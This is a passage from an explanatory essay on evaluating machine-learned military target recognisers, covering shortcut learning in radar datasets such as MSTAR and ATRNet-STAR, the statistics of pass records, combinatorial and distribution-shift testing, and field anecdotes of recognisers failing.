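ATRNet-STAR includes such a test. Networks train on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and are then tested on images from the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's whole-image network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. When Shaya removed the background from both the training and the test images, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, with gains in all three. The background was misleading the network in the new scenes, although it had helped in the training scenes.

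Even so, 30.8% is a very poor score. The whole-image network lost 74 percentage points between the old scenes and the new, and removing the background recovered only eight. Some of the remaining loss may still come from the ground. The square measured 80 pixels on each side, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical "vehicle only" image was still ground. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests, the best result on the same scene change was 33.6%, from a network that also learned to outline the vehicle.

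A new scene also changes how the vehicle itself appears. A building may block the radar from part of it, and nearby trees may add bright echoes on top of it. Training on open ground would not have prepared a network for these changes, even one that ignored the background. Removing the known shortcut would therefore not be enough to turn a System B into a System A.

Several groups have tried to train networks not to rely on the background. Geng and colleagues pasted the vehicles onto other MSTAR clutter during training, which made their networks more robust to swapped backgrounds. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) trains a network to produce the same internal features for an image and for copies with altered clutter. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) separates the vehicle from the clutter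 without needing vehicle outlines, and reports state-of-the-art results on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

Pretraining on radar images did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X is a network that first learned to fill in hidden patches in about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images it scored 99.1%, the same as ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, about six points more than ConvNeXt, and on ATRNet-STAR it was four points ahead. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, possibly because filling in hidden patches teaches a network a lot about terrain, though nobody has tested that explanation.

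The higher background-only scores show only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else. The scene-change results slightly support Shaya's stronger conclusion, because removing the background raised SARATR-X's score from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of about nine points, compared with eight for ConvNeXt. The two networks' ordinary MSTAR scores show no difference between them.

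### Angles missing from the library

A radar recogniser can also fail because the radar views a familiar vehicle from an unfamiliar height. To measure this, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them on images from the others. Each network was trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles, so training on more angles did not mean training on more data.

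Accuracy depended largely on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, but one trained on images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because fewer of its images came from 30°, the angle nearest the test. The result might be different with far more data at every angle.

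In separate benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15° on more than twice as many images as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Shaya's scores at the same angles were 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4%. The extra data helped at 30° but made no useful difference at 60°.

*SAR automatic target recognition based on convolutional neural networks*, an earlier MSTAR paper, reports a far better result, an average of 97.8% at 15°, 30° and 45° after training at 17° alone. However, the standard MSTAR set that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe has images at 30° and 45° for only three of the ten vehicles. Telling three vehicles apart is much easier than telling 40 types apart, and one of the three is the BRDM-2, the vehicle with the bright background in the JPEG copies.

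Military recognisers usually compare an image with a reference library, and real libraries have gaps. Shaya imitated these gaps by providing images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at both the training and test angles, and images of the other ten at the training angle only. Shaya rotated the groups so that every type was among the ten at some point.

| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on those 30 types |
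|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Filling most of the library made recognition worse for the vehicles still missing from it. At the largest gap, the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Shaya's explanation is that the general look of a 60° image had become a cue, because only those 30 types looked like that in training. If so, this is another shortcut, and hiding the ground would not reveal it.

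The operator would have little reason to suspect an error, because the system does reasonably well on the 30 types at the new angle and usually labels a missing type as a vehicle from the library instead of answering "unknown". In a military library, a lorry with no images at steep angles might be labelled a missile launcher. Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The radar's angle is always known, so software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This works for angle because the system records it, but the image file contains no measure of how much one kind of ground differs from another.

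### From public images to systems in service

The data behind military recognisers are secret, so outsiders can't repeat these controls on them. The percentages from MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR are not estimates of how any system in service performs. Military systems may have the advantage of more images, and of information that Shaya's networks did not have, such as the phase of the returning wave. In the benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues, the two networks that used phase did better than most others after a change of scene but worse than the others after a change of depression angle.

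Other differences make the real task harder. Each image in these research sets is a small crop with a vehicle already in it. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993) describes a fuller system. It first searches a large scene for bright spots, then discards natural objects such as trees, and finally rejects man-made objects that aren't targets and names the rest. The standard MSTAR test covers only the naming, and a network that must pick one of ten military vehicles will give a tractor one of those ten labels.

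The conditions that produced the shortcut could easily arise in secret collections too. Radar images of known vehicles are expensive to make, since someone has to obtain the vehicles, park them and fly over them repeatedly. ATRNet-STAR, which was designed to avoid MSTAR's background problem, took nearly two years to make. A military collection made at one or two test ranges would be at similar risk unless its makers moved the vehicles around and used each location for either training or testing, but not both.

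The background control worked because people had suspected the clutter since 2004, and because clutter occupies a separate part of the image that a mask can cover. Other possible shortcuts are on the vehicle itself. The standard MSTAR set has only one physical vehicle for each of eight of the ten types, and that vehicle appears in both the training and the test images. A network could learn the fittings and dents of one T-62 instead of the features that all T-62s share. It would still do very well in the vehicle-only control, and only testing it on a second T-62 would reveal the problem.

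When the suspect region of the image is known, the check takes only two extra training runs, one for Shaya's background-only control and one for the vehicle-only control. A manufacturer could report the resulting percentages to a buyer without showing anyone a secret image.

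## What a record of passed tests can prove

Masking the background works when somebody already suspects that the system relies on it. Often nobody has a specific suspicion, and a buyer has to judge a learned system by how many trials it has run and how many it has failed. A statistician can use those counts to put a limit on the failure rate, but only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real use.

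### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of trials. It then passes $n$ independent trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of $p$. By convention, a tester rejects every value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

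$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A tester needs 299 passes without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. A system that fails 1% of the time will still pass all 299 trials about once in twenty attempts.

A clean run is weaker evidence if the manufacturer can start again after a failure. Suppose engineers respond to each failure with an ineffective fix, then restart the count. A system with a 1% failure rate has a slightly better than even chance of producing a clean run within 14 attempts. The buyer therefore needs to see the abandoned runs as well as the last one.

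Even a fix that works weakens the evidence from earlier tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only remedy it offers is another long run without failure. Retraining a network can change every weight in it, so tests passed before retraining are evidence about a different system.

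### Very low failure rates

Some equipment has to fail so rarely that nobody could run enough trials to prove it. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

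Butler and Finelli then examined two ways round the problem. One is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. For one program, the extrapolation showed that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them lowers the failure rate less.

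The other way around the problem is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million inputs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Networks that vote have the same weakness if they were trained on the same pictures. All eight radar networks that Li, Yang and colleagues examined relied partly on clutter, so a majority of them could easily make the same mistake.

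Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time $t$ is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another million is about 0.1%. For an observer to believe the chance of a million hours without failure is 50% after seeing only 1,000, they must have believed it was nearly 50% before the test began.

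Few people would demand one failure in a billion from a target recogniser. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because commanders also want protection from the enemy. They also mention a guideline for British nuclear plants, under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that a system meets that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could stage that many live drone attacks, but running a recogniser on that many stored images is easy if somebody has them. The harder problem is where the images come from.

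### When the trials don't match use

Suppose a recogniser fails 0.1% of the time in familiar conditions and 80% of the time in snow, an unfamiliar condition that makes up 1% of its use. Its true failure rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.80 \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9%. If all the trials take place in familiar conditions, testers will measure about 0.1%, a ninth of the true rate, and further trials will only make them surer of the wrong number.

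Testers who have some snow images can correct for the mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) re-weights the results for each class of test case by how often that class is expected to occur in use. An operational design domain is the car industry's name for an operating envelope. In the example, a test set split equally between the two conditions would give a raw failure rate of about 40%, and weights of 99 to 1 would bring it back to 0.9%. Re-weighting can't correct for a condition that has no test cases, and the weights are hard to estimate. The paper says that modelling how often every condition occurs seems impossible at first sight, and for a weapon the frequencies depend on where the next war is and in what month it starts.

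In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, advise assessors to compare the test data with samples from the place of use. Before a war, there may be no such samples. The paper concedes that it is hard to predict how an environment may change.

A newer method is designed to bound the chance of encountering a type of failure nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt a technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. Their bound stays valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop, so stopping when the result looks good does not invalidate it. The researchers tried the method on records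 of AI agents writing software, with failures sorted into 538 types. Certifying that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure took 3,045 sessions on average.

The guarantee is useful, but it requires test tasks drawn from the same distribution as real ones. Li and colleagues allow the distributions to differ if the tester knows the ratio of each task's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests, and if that ratio has an upper limit. When a condition occurs in use but never in the tests, the ratio has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not apply.

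Tests can be less independent than they look. If a drone takes 3,000 images over ten days, the images amount to only ten trials of how the system handles different days' weather. If it passes all ten, the upper bound on the share of days that would defeat it is 26%. Neighbouring radar images of one parked vehicle are also not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

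### How far a clean record separates A from B

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system equally likely to be a System A or a System B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let A pass every trial, and let B fail every trial with snow and pass all the others. If a fraction $q$ of trials contain snow, B survives $n$ trials with probability $(1-q)^n$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

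$$\frac{P(B \mid n \text{ passes})}{P(A \mid n \text{ passes})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times (1-q)^n .$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. The table shows the probability that the system is B, starting from even odds.

| Passes | Snow in 1 trial in 100 | Snow in 1 trial in 1,000 | No snow in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|
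| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 50% |

In the last column, $q$ is zero and the likelihood ratio is always 1. Both systems would pass every test, so a perfect record doesn't favor either, and the evaluator stays at 50% however many tests they pass.

A few trials in snow would be much stronger evidence. Suppose, more realistically, that B fails 80% of the time in snow and A fails 5% of the time. Each pass in snow multiplies the odds that the system is B by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so three independent passes bring that probability below 1%. If snow turns up by chance in one trial in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials to get three in snow, but they could run those three in an afternoon if they thought to test in snow.

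Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of the argument for any tester who sees only a system's outputs. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test data include hardly any snow, sold to somebody who lives where it snows constantly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a test contains the triggering condition, $\delta$ the chance that it occurs in use, and $L$ the extra loss when it does. After $m$ random tests, any estimate of the risk in use can be wrong on average by at least

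$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

For a car that always drives in snow and always fails there, $\delta$ and $L$ are both 1. If the tests contain no snow, the guaranteed error is 25 percentage points, however many tests there are.

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. This hardly helps if the triggering inputs are scattered unpredictably among all possible inputs, as they might be if an enemy had planted the fault. Snow is easier to test for, because a tester can guess that it might matter. The proof therefore shows that random testing can't reveal a fault if the condition that triggers it never comes up, but it doesn't show that testing can't reveal ordinary shortcuts.

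### Covering the combinations

The tests have to include the triggering condition, but testing every combination of conditions can require millions of tests. Ten factors, such as season, time of day, range, viewing angle and camouflage, with five levels each, give $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each combination once would cover only one vehicle and one photograph of each scene.

Combinatorial testing makes the list manageable by covering every small group of levels instead of every full combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and a well-designed set of a few dozen tests, called a covering array, can cover them all. If a system fails when snow coincides with a low sun, regardless of the other eight factors, at least one test in the set will include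 that pair.

The case for testing only small groups of factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors trigger most failures and that researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six. NIST says that testing all pairs is not enough, and suggests covering groups of five to seven factors for autonomous vehicles. Six factors with five levels each have 15,625 combinations, so full six-way coverage takes at least that many tests, which is far fewer than 9.8 million but far more than a few dozen.

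Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, say that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing for learned systems depends on how testers model the input factors and their values. If testers leave snow off the list, a system can pass every listed combination without being tested in snow. If the factors are properties of the scene, the list will also miss a shortcut the system has learned from the images, such as the brightness of a JPEG copy. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first reduce continuous quantities to a finite set of values. A recogniser that passes at depression angles of 15° and 30° may still fail at 22°.

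The method also assumes that a system that passes one test of a combination would pass any other test of it. In handwritten software, a bug may lie in code that runs whenever two settings coincide, so a single test can expose it. A neural network responds to the whole image, so it may pass on one photograph of a tank in snow and fail on the next. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that comprehensive testing of a large system is feasible only when testers can interpolate between test points, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to make this easy.

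In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what testers miss when they try only a small set of combinations. They gave four fairly small vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the wording of the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested every question with all 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of an image change with a text change.

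The two strongest models failed at least one combination of changes on 26% to 29% of the questions where they had passed every test of a single change. The overall failure rate on those combinations was below 0.6%, so an average would have hidden the problem. Passing the harshest tests didn't guarantee passing milder ones either. Of the questions where the models also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they failed some other combination on 11% to 14%.

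Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays of 25 tests, treating the two kinds of damage and their two strengths as four factors. The arrays covered every pair of levels but found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%. Many failures depended on a particular setting of all four factors, which pairwise coverage does not guarantee to include. Typing errors are a minor concern for military systems, and the percentages would differ for another system. But the result contradicts the hope that a learned system's faults will mostly involve one or two factors at a time.

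### Evidence from before the tests

An engineer may object that nobody starts at even odds, because the manufacturer has built recognisers before, its methods are good, and earlier models worked. If this evidence puts the initial probability of System B at 5%, then 3,000 passed trials, with snow in one of every thousand, lower it to about 0.3%. Using prior evidence this way is fair and much better than starting from ignorance. But if none of the trials include snow, the probability stays at 5%, and all the confidence about snow comes from the earlier evidence.

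Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a development method's track record justifies. An assessor who begins with no opinion and sees the method succeed in all of $n$ projects should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. The calculation assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

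Similarity is even harder to argue for learned systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of one network, as similar as two products could be, yet the copies performed differently on damaged photographs. If a recogniser worked well in snow, that is some evidence that its successor will too, but the successor still needs to be tested in snow.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system's failure rate is below some target. They then calculate confidence in the system from the least favourable detailed beliefs consistent with that statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this method to trials that may not be independent. In that case, oddly, a long enough run without failures lowers confidence in the system when the prior evidence is weak.

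A made-up example shows how this can happen. An assessor is 90% sure that a system fails 0.1% of the time in independent trials. The assessor gives the other 10% to the possibility that the system fails 10% of the time and the trials are so alike that they all pass or all fail together. After 100 passes, the assessor is still 90% sure of the good system. After 3,000, that has dropped to 33%, because a system with a 0.1% failure rate would probably have failed by then, while trials that all give the same result would keep passing once the first had passed. An assessor with good reason to think that the system might never fail would not lose confidence in this way, but that reason has to come from something other than the passes.

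Service records can also supply prior evidence if they are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count failures without separating false alarms from misses can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A weapon's log may be worse, because someone on the ground has to establish what the weapon hit.

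The remaining proposal is to combine all the evidence in a structured safety argument, which divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Salako and Muhammad describe a recent version called Assurance 2.0, which requires the argument to explicitly address defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false. In the example, one of the smaller claims would be that the test images match the conditions at the front, and the lack of snow images would be a defeater. Writing that down lets a buyer see the gap and perhaps rule out using the system in snow. To approve the system for use in snow, the buyer still needs trials in snow or other evidence of how the network will behave there.

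## Tests under new conditions and results from the field

Testers can deliberately try a system on data unlike its development data, without waiting for a change such as snow. They can keep whole sites out of the development data, corrupt images, build artificial scenes, or ask people to try to deceive the system. Each method breaks some of the correlations that a learned shortcut depends on and leaves others intact.

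### Ways to leave the development data

In a random split, every site contributes images to both training and testing. Testers can instead hold out every image from one site, season or sensor, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out images. WILDS, a widely used collection of datasets, works this way, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of its tasks. In the first, networks train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and are scored only on the region of the world where they do worst. In the second, they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations. In the third, they detect tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images.

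Testing a system at a new site exposes it to real changes that testers didn't have to imagine. But the changes come all at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it. The test also can't reveal a shortcut that works at every site. If crews everywhere park their tanks on ground that the tracks have churned up, testing on a site held out of training won't show whether the system recognizes the tanks or the mud.

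The size of the drop in performance can also mislead. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how road users will move, points out that a weak predictor may lose little because it was already performing poorly. It therefore compares each model both with a naive predictor that is given neither the map nor the other road users, and with the same model trained without the shift. A buyer of recognisers needs both comparisons, since a fall in accuracy from 55% to 52% looks steadier than a fall from 95% to 70% but leaves a much worse system.

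In a cheaper test, testers add computed fog, blur, noise or glare to held-out pictures at several strengths and record the accuracy for each. CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set, applies 19 such changes to small photographs. Because only one thing changes at a time, a drop in accuracy points to a cause. The weakness is that the background stays the same, so a network that relies on mud to recognize a tank may still pass when fog is added. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the WILDS benchmark showed large performance gaps on natural shifts, even for training methods that excelled on synthetic ones.

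In simulation, a renderer draws scenes from three-dimensional models, so testers can put any vehicle on any ground in any sunlight, and can completely reverse a background cue. Miller and colleagues used a simple version, in which networks estimated the position of household objects in rendered images and then faced new lighting and textures. Such tests measure accuracy for each combination the testers choose to render. But a renderer includes only what its makers put into it, and they may leave out slush on the hull or ice on the lens. A network can also respond to peculiarities of the rendering, so testers need some real pictures to check whether the simulated scores carry over to real scenes.

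A red team tries to make the system fail and lists the inputs that worked. The list may include conditions that no tester had written down, which ordinary testers can then check for. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the team picks inputs that it expects to cause failures. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends red teams for finding attacks that use camouflage, concealment and deception. The same report calls it intractable to test for every trigger an enemy might have planted in the training data. A red team may also find nothing because it ran out of time or ideas.

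The National Academies give the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing conditions, which they write will not be accurate in them. That is too strong as a general rule, since a System A would still be accurate there. The missing data is a reason to test the model in the cold, and the model may pass.

### Whether one result predicts another

Nobody can test every condition, so it would help a great deal if accuracy in one predicted accuracy in another. Miller and colleagues found that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data along one axis and its accuracy on shifted data along the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

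$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } P) + b .$$

Here $P$ is the familiar condition, $Q$ is the new one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, accuracy drops by a predictable amount. A model that scores 95% in the familiar condition would score 74% in the new one, and a model that scores 99% would score 91%.

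The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models on the satellite task. Changing a network's design, amount of training data or training time usually moved it along the line rather than off it. If that held for military recognisers, testers could score a few in snow, draw the line, and predict the next one's score in snow without another winter trial.

A weaker version of the finding has held up well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as large as the standard ImageNet photograph collection but otherwise as different from it as they could. When they trained the main network designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A ranking helps a buyer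 choose between two image recognition systems, but the buyer also needs to know how often the better one will be wrong.

In the 2021 study, the linear relationship between accuracy under familiar and new conditions was weaker or absent for a few changes in conditions, including some kinds of added image noise, one version of the wildlife task and the hospital task. Among models that scored 95% on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Varying the training images reduced it greatly but did not eliminate it.

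Teney, Oh and colleagues looked at the same task more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). ("ID" and "OOD" mean familiar and shifted data.) They retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every case, the versions that did slightly better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they added a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer to use different features. They found some reversal of this kind in four of five other datasets.

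They also showed how earlier studies could have missed it. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the falling pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical line instead, because accuracy on familiar data was similar while accuracy on data from the new hospital varied widely.

A made-up example shows how such a reversal comes about. In the development data, suppose the background gives the right answer 95% of the time and the vehicle's shape 90%. At a new site the background is right only 30% of the time, and the shape 85%. A network that goes by the background in a share $r$ of the pictures, and by the shape in the rest, has these accuracies:

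$$\text{familiar} = 0.90 + 0.05\,r, \qquad \text{new} = 0.85 - 0.55\,r .$$

| Share of pictures decided by background | Familiar data | New site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Half | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| All | 95% | 30% |

For each percentage point gained on familiar data, accuracy at the new site falls by eleven points, so an engineer who picks the system with the best held-out score picks the one that does worst at the new site. If the networks all rely on the background equally and differ only in how well they read shapes, both accuracies rise together. The relationship between the two accuracies therefore depends on how the networks differ and on whether the background still predicts the right answer at the new site.

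Wrong training labels can also cause a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to read digits whose colour hinted at the answer, and some of the training labels were deliberately wrong. When the networks trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together as usual. The same reversal appeared in satellite images from the collection behind the WILDS task, where Miller and colleagues had found that the two accuracies rose together closely along a line.

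Two papers from 2025 give reasons to distrust the rising line as a sign of safety. In one of them, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions a shift must meet to reveal that a network depends on a shortcut, and showed that the line disappears when a shift meets them. Most of the leading test collections still produce the line, which suggests that they don't test for dependence on the shortcut. System B might also do well on such a collection, so a good result there doesn't show that a recogniser is safe.

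Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that an average score can hide worse performance on part of the data. Suppose snow makes up a fifth of the shifted test images. A new version of a recogniser improves from 90% to 95% on the other images but falls from 60% to 50% in snow. Its overall score still rises from 84% to 86%. The researchers wrote a program that searches shifted test sets for groups of images where this happens, and some of the groups contained more than half of the set. Any such search will turn up a few groups by chance, but the images in these groups had recognisable content in common, so chance is a poor explanation. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the model with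 the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data.

### Predicting without a full test

Several groups have tried to estimate accuracy in a new condition from unlabelled pictures, which are much easier to get than labelled ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) counts how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Where networks' accuracy in the new condition follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy in the original one, their rate of agreement follows a similar line, and testers can measure agreement without knowing any right answers. The method can fail when networks share a shortcut, because they may agree on a wrong answer.

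*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many such methods and found that they failed on datasets where a strong shortcut separated the groups. When it divided images into groups without a strong shortcut, five of the methods ranked models roughly correctly, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods therefore fail in the case where a buyer most needs them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the failures to the methods' reliance on the outputs of the model under test, and adds a second, broadly trained model as an outside check.

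*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) tries to predict how well networks will perform in a new condition without using images from it. It compares the internal pathways that a network uses for each class and ranks networks by the result. Its central proof shows that a network with perfect accuracy in the new condition must keep these pathways intact, but not that a network with intact pathways will be accurate.

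*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) makes a more practical proposal. It studies data from several sources where the source helps predict the label. A model's accuracy on its worst group in familiar data did not reliably predict its accuracy on its worst group after a shift. But when testers varied the strength of the shift in steps, worst-group accuracy changed along a straight line, so they could estimate the result at other strengths. The made-up recogniser behaves in a similar way. If the background indicates the right label in a share $m$ of the test pictures, and the shape does in 85%, overall accuracy is $0.85(1-r) + rm$. As $m$ varies, the slope of the line is $r$, the network's dependence on the background. Testers could measure $r$ with a few batches of pictures that put different shares of the tanks on mud, but only if they already suspected that the mud mattered.

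Training a system against some shortcuts may also protect it from others. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two fairly small vision-language models on pictures in which various shortcuts fail. As the training covered more kinds of shortcut, the models became more accurate on kinds they had not seen. They also became less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a buyer who tested only on ordinary pictures would have chosen a less robust version.

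### An Air Force recogniser and eight Marines

Evidence from military systems consists mostly of accuracy figures, and a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a system relied on a wrong cue. The target may look different in the new place, or the camera may be worse, and people might find the new pictures harder too. To show that the system relied on a wrong cue, researchers have to change only that cue, as they did when they masked the vehicles in radar images.

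In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy on the second sensor's data at "maybe about 25 percent". The 90% in the headline is the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not its accuracy on the earlier data.

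The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from this account which change caused the drop in accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. The change of angle alone could have caused it, since radar recognisers lose much of their accuracy when only the angle changes. Accuracy fell steeply and the system's confidence was badly inflated, but the case doesn't show that the system relied on a wrong cue. The evidence is a general's spoken estimate, with no published test report to support it.

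Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the story of the Marines to Paul Scharre in an interview for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Task & Purpose's retelling, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to train its software to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a stripped fir tree. The software detected none of the eight.

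Scharre's explanation is that the system had learned to detect people walking. Of the field cases, this one comes closest to showing that a system relied on a wrong cue, because the Marines chose changes that would defeat that cue. The somersaults are the best evidence because they left the whole body in view, so a detector that missed them probably depended on an upright shape or a walking movement. The box is weaker evidence because it hid the people, although a guard would have been suspicious of a moving box with giggling coming from it. Neither account includes the number of walking Marines the system detected that day. Without that control, we cannot rule out that the detector was bad or badly placed.

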